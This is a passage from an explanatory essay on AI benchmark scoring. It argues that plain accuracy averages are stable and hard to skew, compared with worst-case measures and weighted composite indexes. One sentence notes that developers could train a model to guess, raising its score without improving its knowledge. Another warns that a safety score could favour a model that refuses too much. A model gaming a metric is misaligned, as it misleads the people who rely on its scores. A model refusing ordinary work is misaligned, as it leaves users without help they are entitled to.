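One advantage of averages is their stability. AA-Omniscience has both public and private questions. Across 86 models, net scores averaged only 0.2 points lower on the public set than on the private one. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.991, so they would rank the models in almost the same order. The mean of the worst 1% is much less stable because it depends on so few answers.

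More testing also makes the estimate of an average more precise fairly quickly. Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1* (2026) checks whether companies that host the same model deliver the same accuracy. It increased the number of runs per question from 10 to 25 in its test of recall from long documents, corrected two answers and updated the grading model. The typical 95% confidence interval narrowed from ±4.7 points to ±2.6. But 15 extra runs per question would do little to measure a failure that happens once in 10,000 attempts.

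A second advantage of a plain average is that nobody can skew it by choosing convenient weights. The comparison of Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra shows how easily weights could change a ranking. A company whose model guesses a lot could argue for a penalty of 1 point per wrong answer, and a rival with a cautious model could argue for 2. Both penalties are defensible, and each would favour the company proposing it.

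This argument doesn't apply to composite scores, which average several tests using chosen weights. When Artificial Analysis introduced version 5 of its Intelligence Index, with new tests and new weights, the best closed model's lead over the best open one grew from 3 points to 12. The change may well have improved the index, but the models hadn't changed. A plain average also doesn't stop developers from training a model to guess, which could raise its accuracy without teaching it anything.

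Averages are also adequate for many everyday uses. If every error does about the same harm, the system with the fewest errors does the least harm, and severity weights add nothing. This is roughly the case when errors do little harm and are easy to spot. A programmer whose code fails to run sees the problem at once and can ask for another version. Someone who asks for ten party ideas loses nothing if two of them are silly. For these users, a model that is right more often is better, and a complicated safety score could lead them to choose one that refuses too much.

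Whether someone notices an error depends on who they are as well as on the task. A pharmacist might immediately spot an impossible dose that a patient reading the same answer might take.
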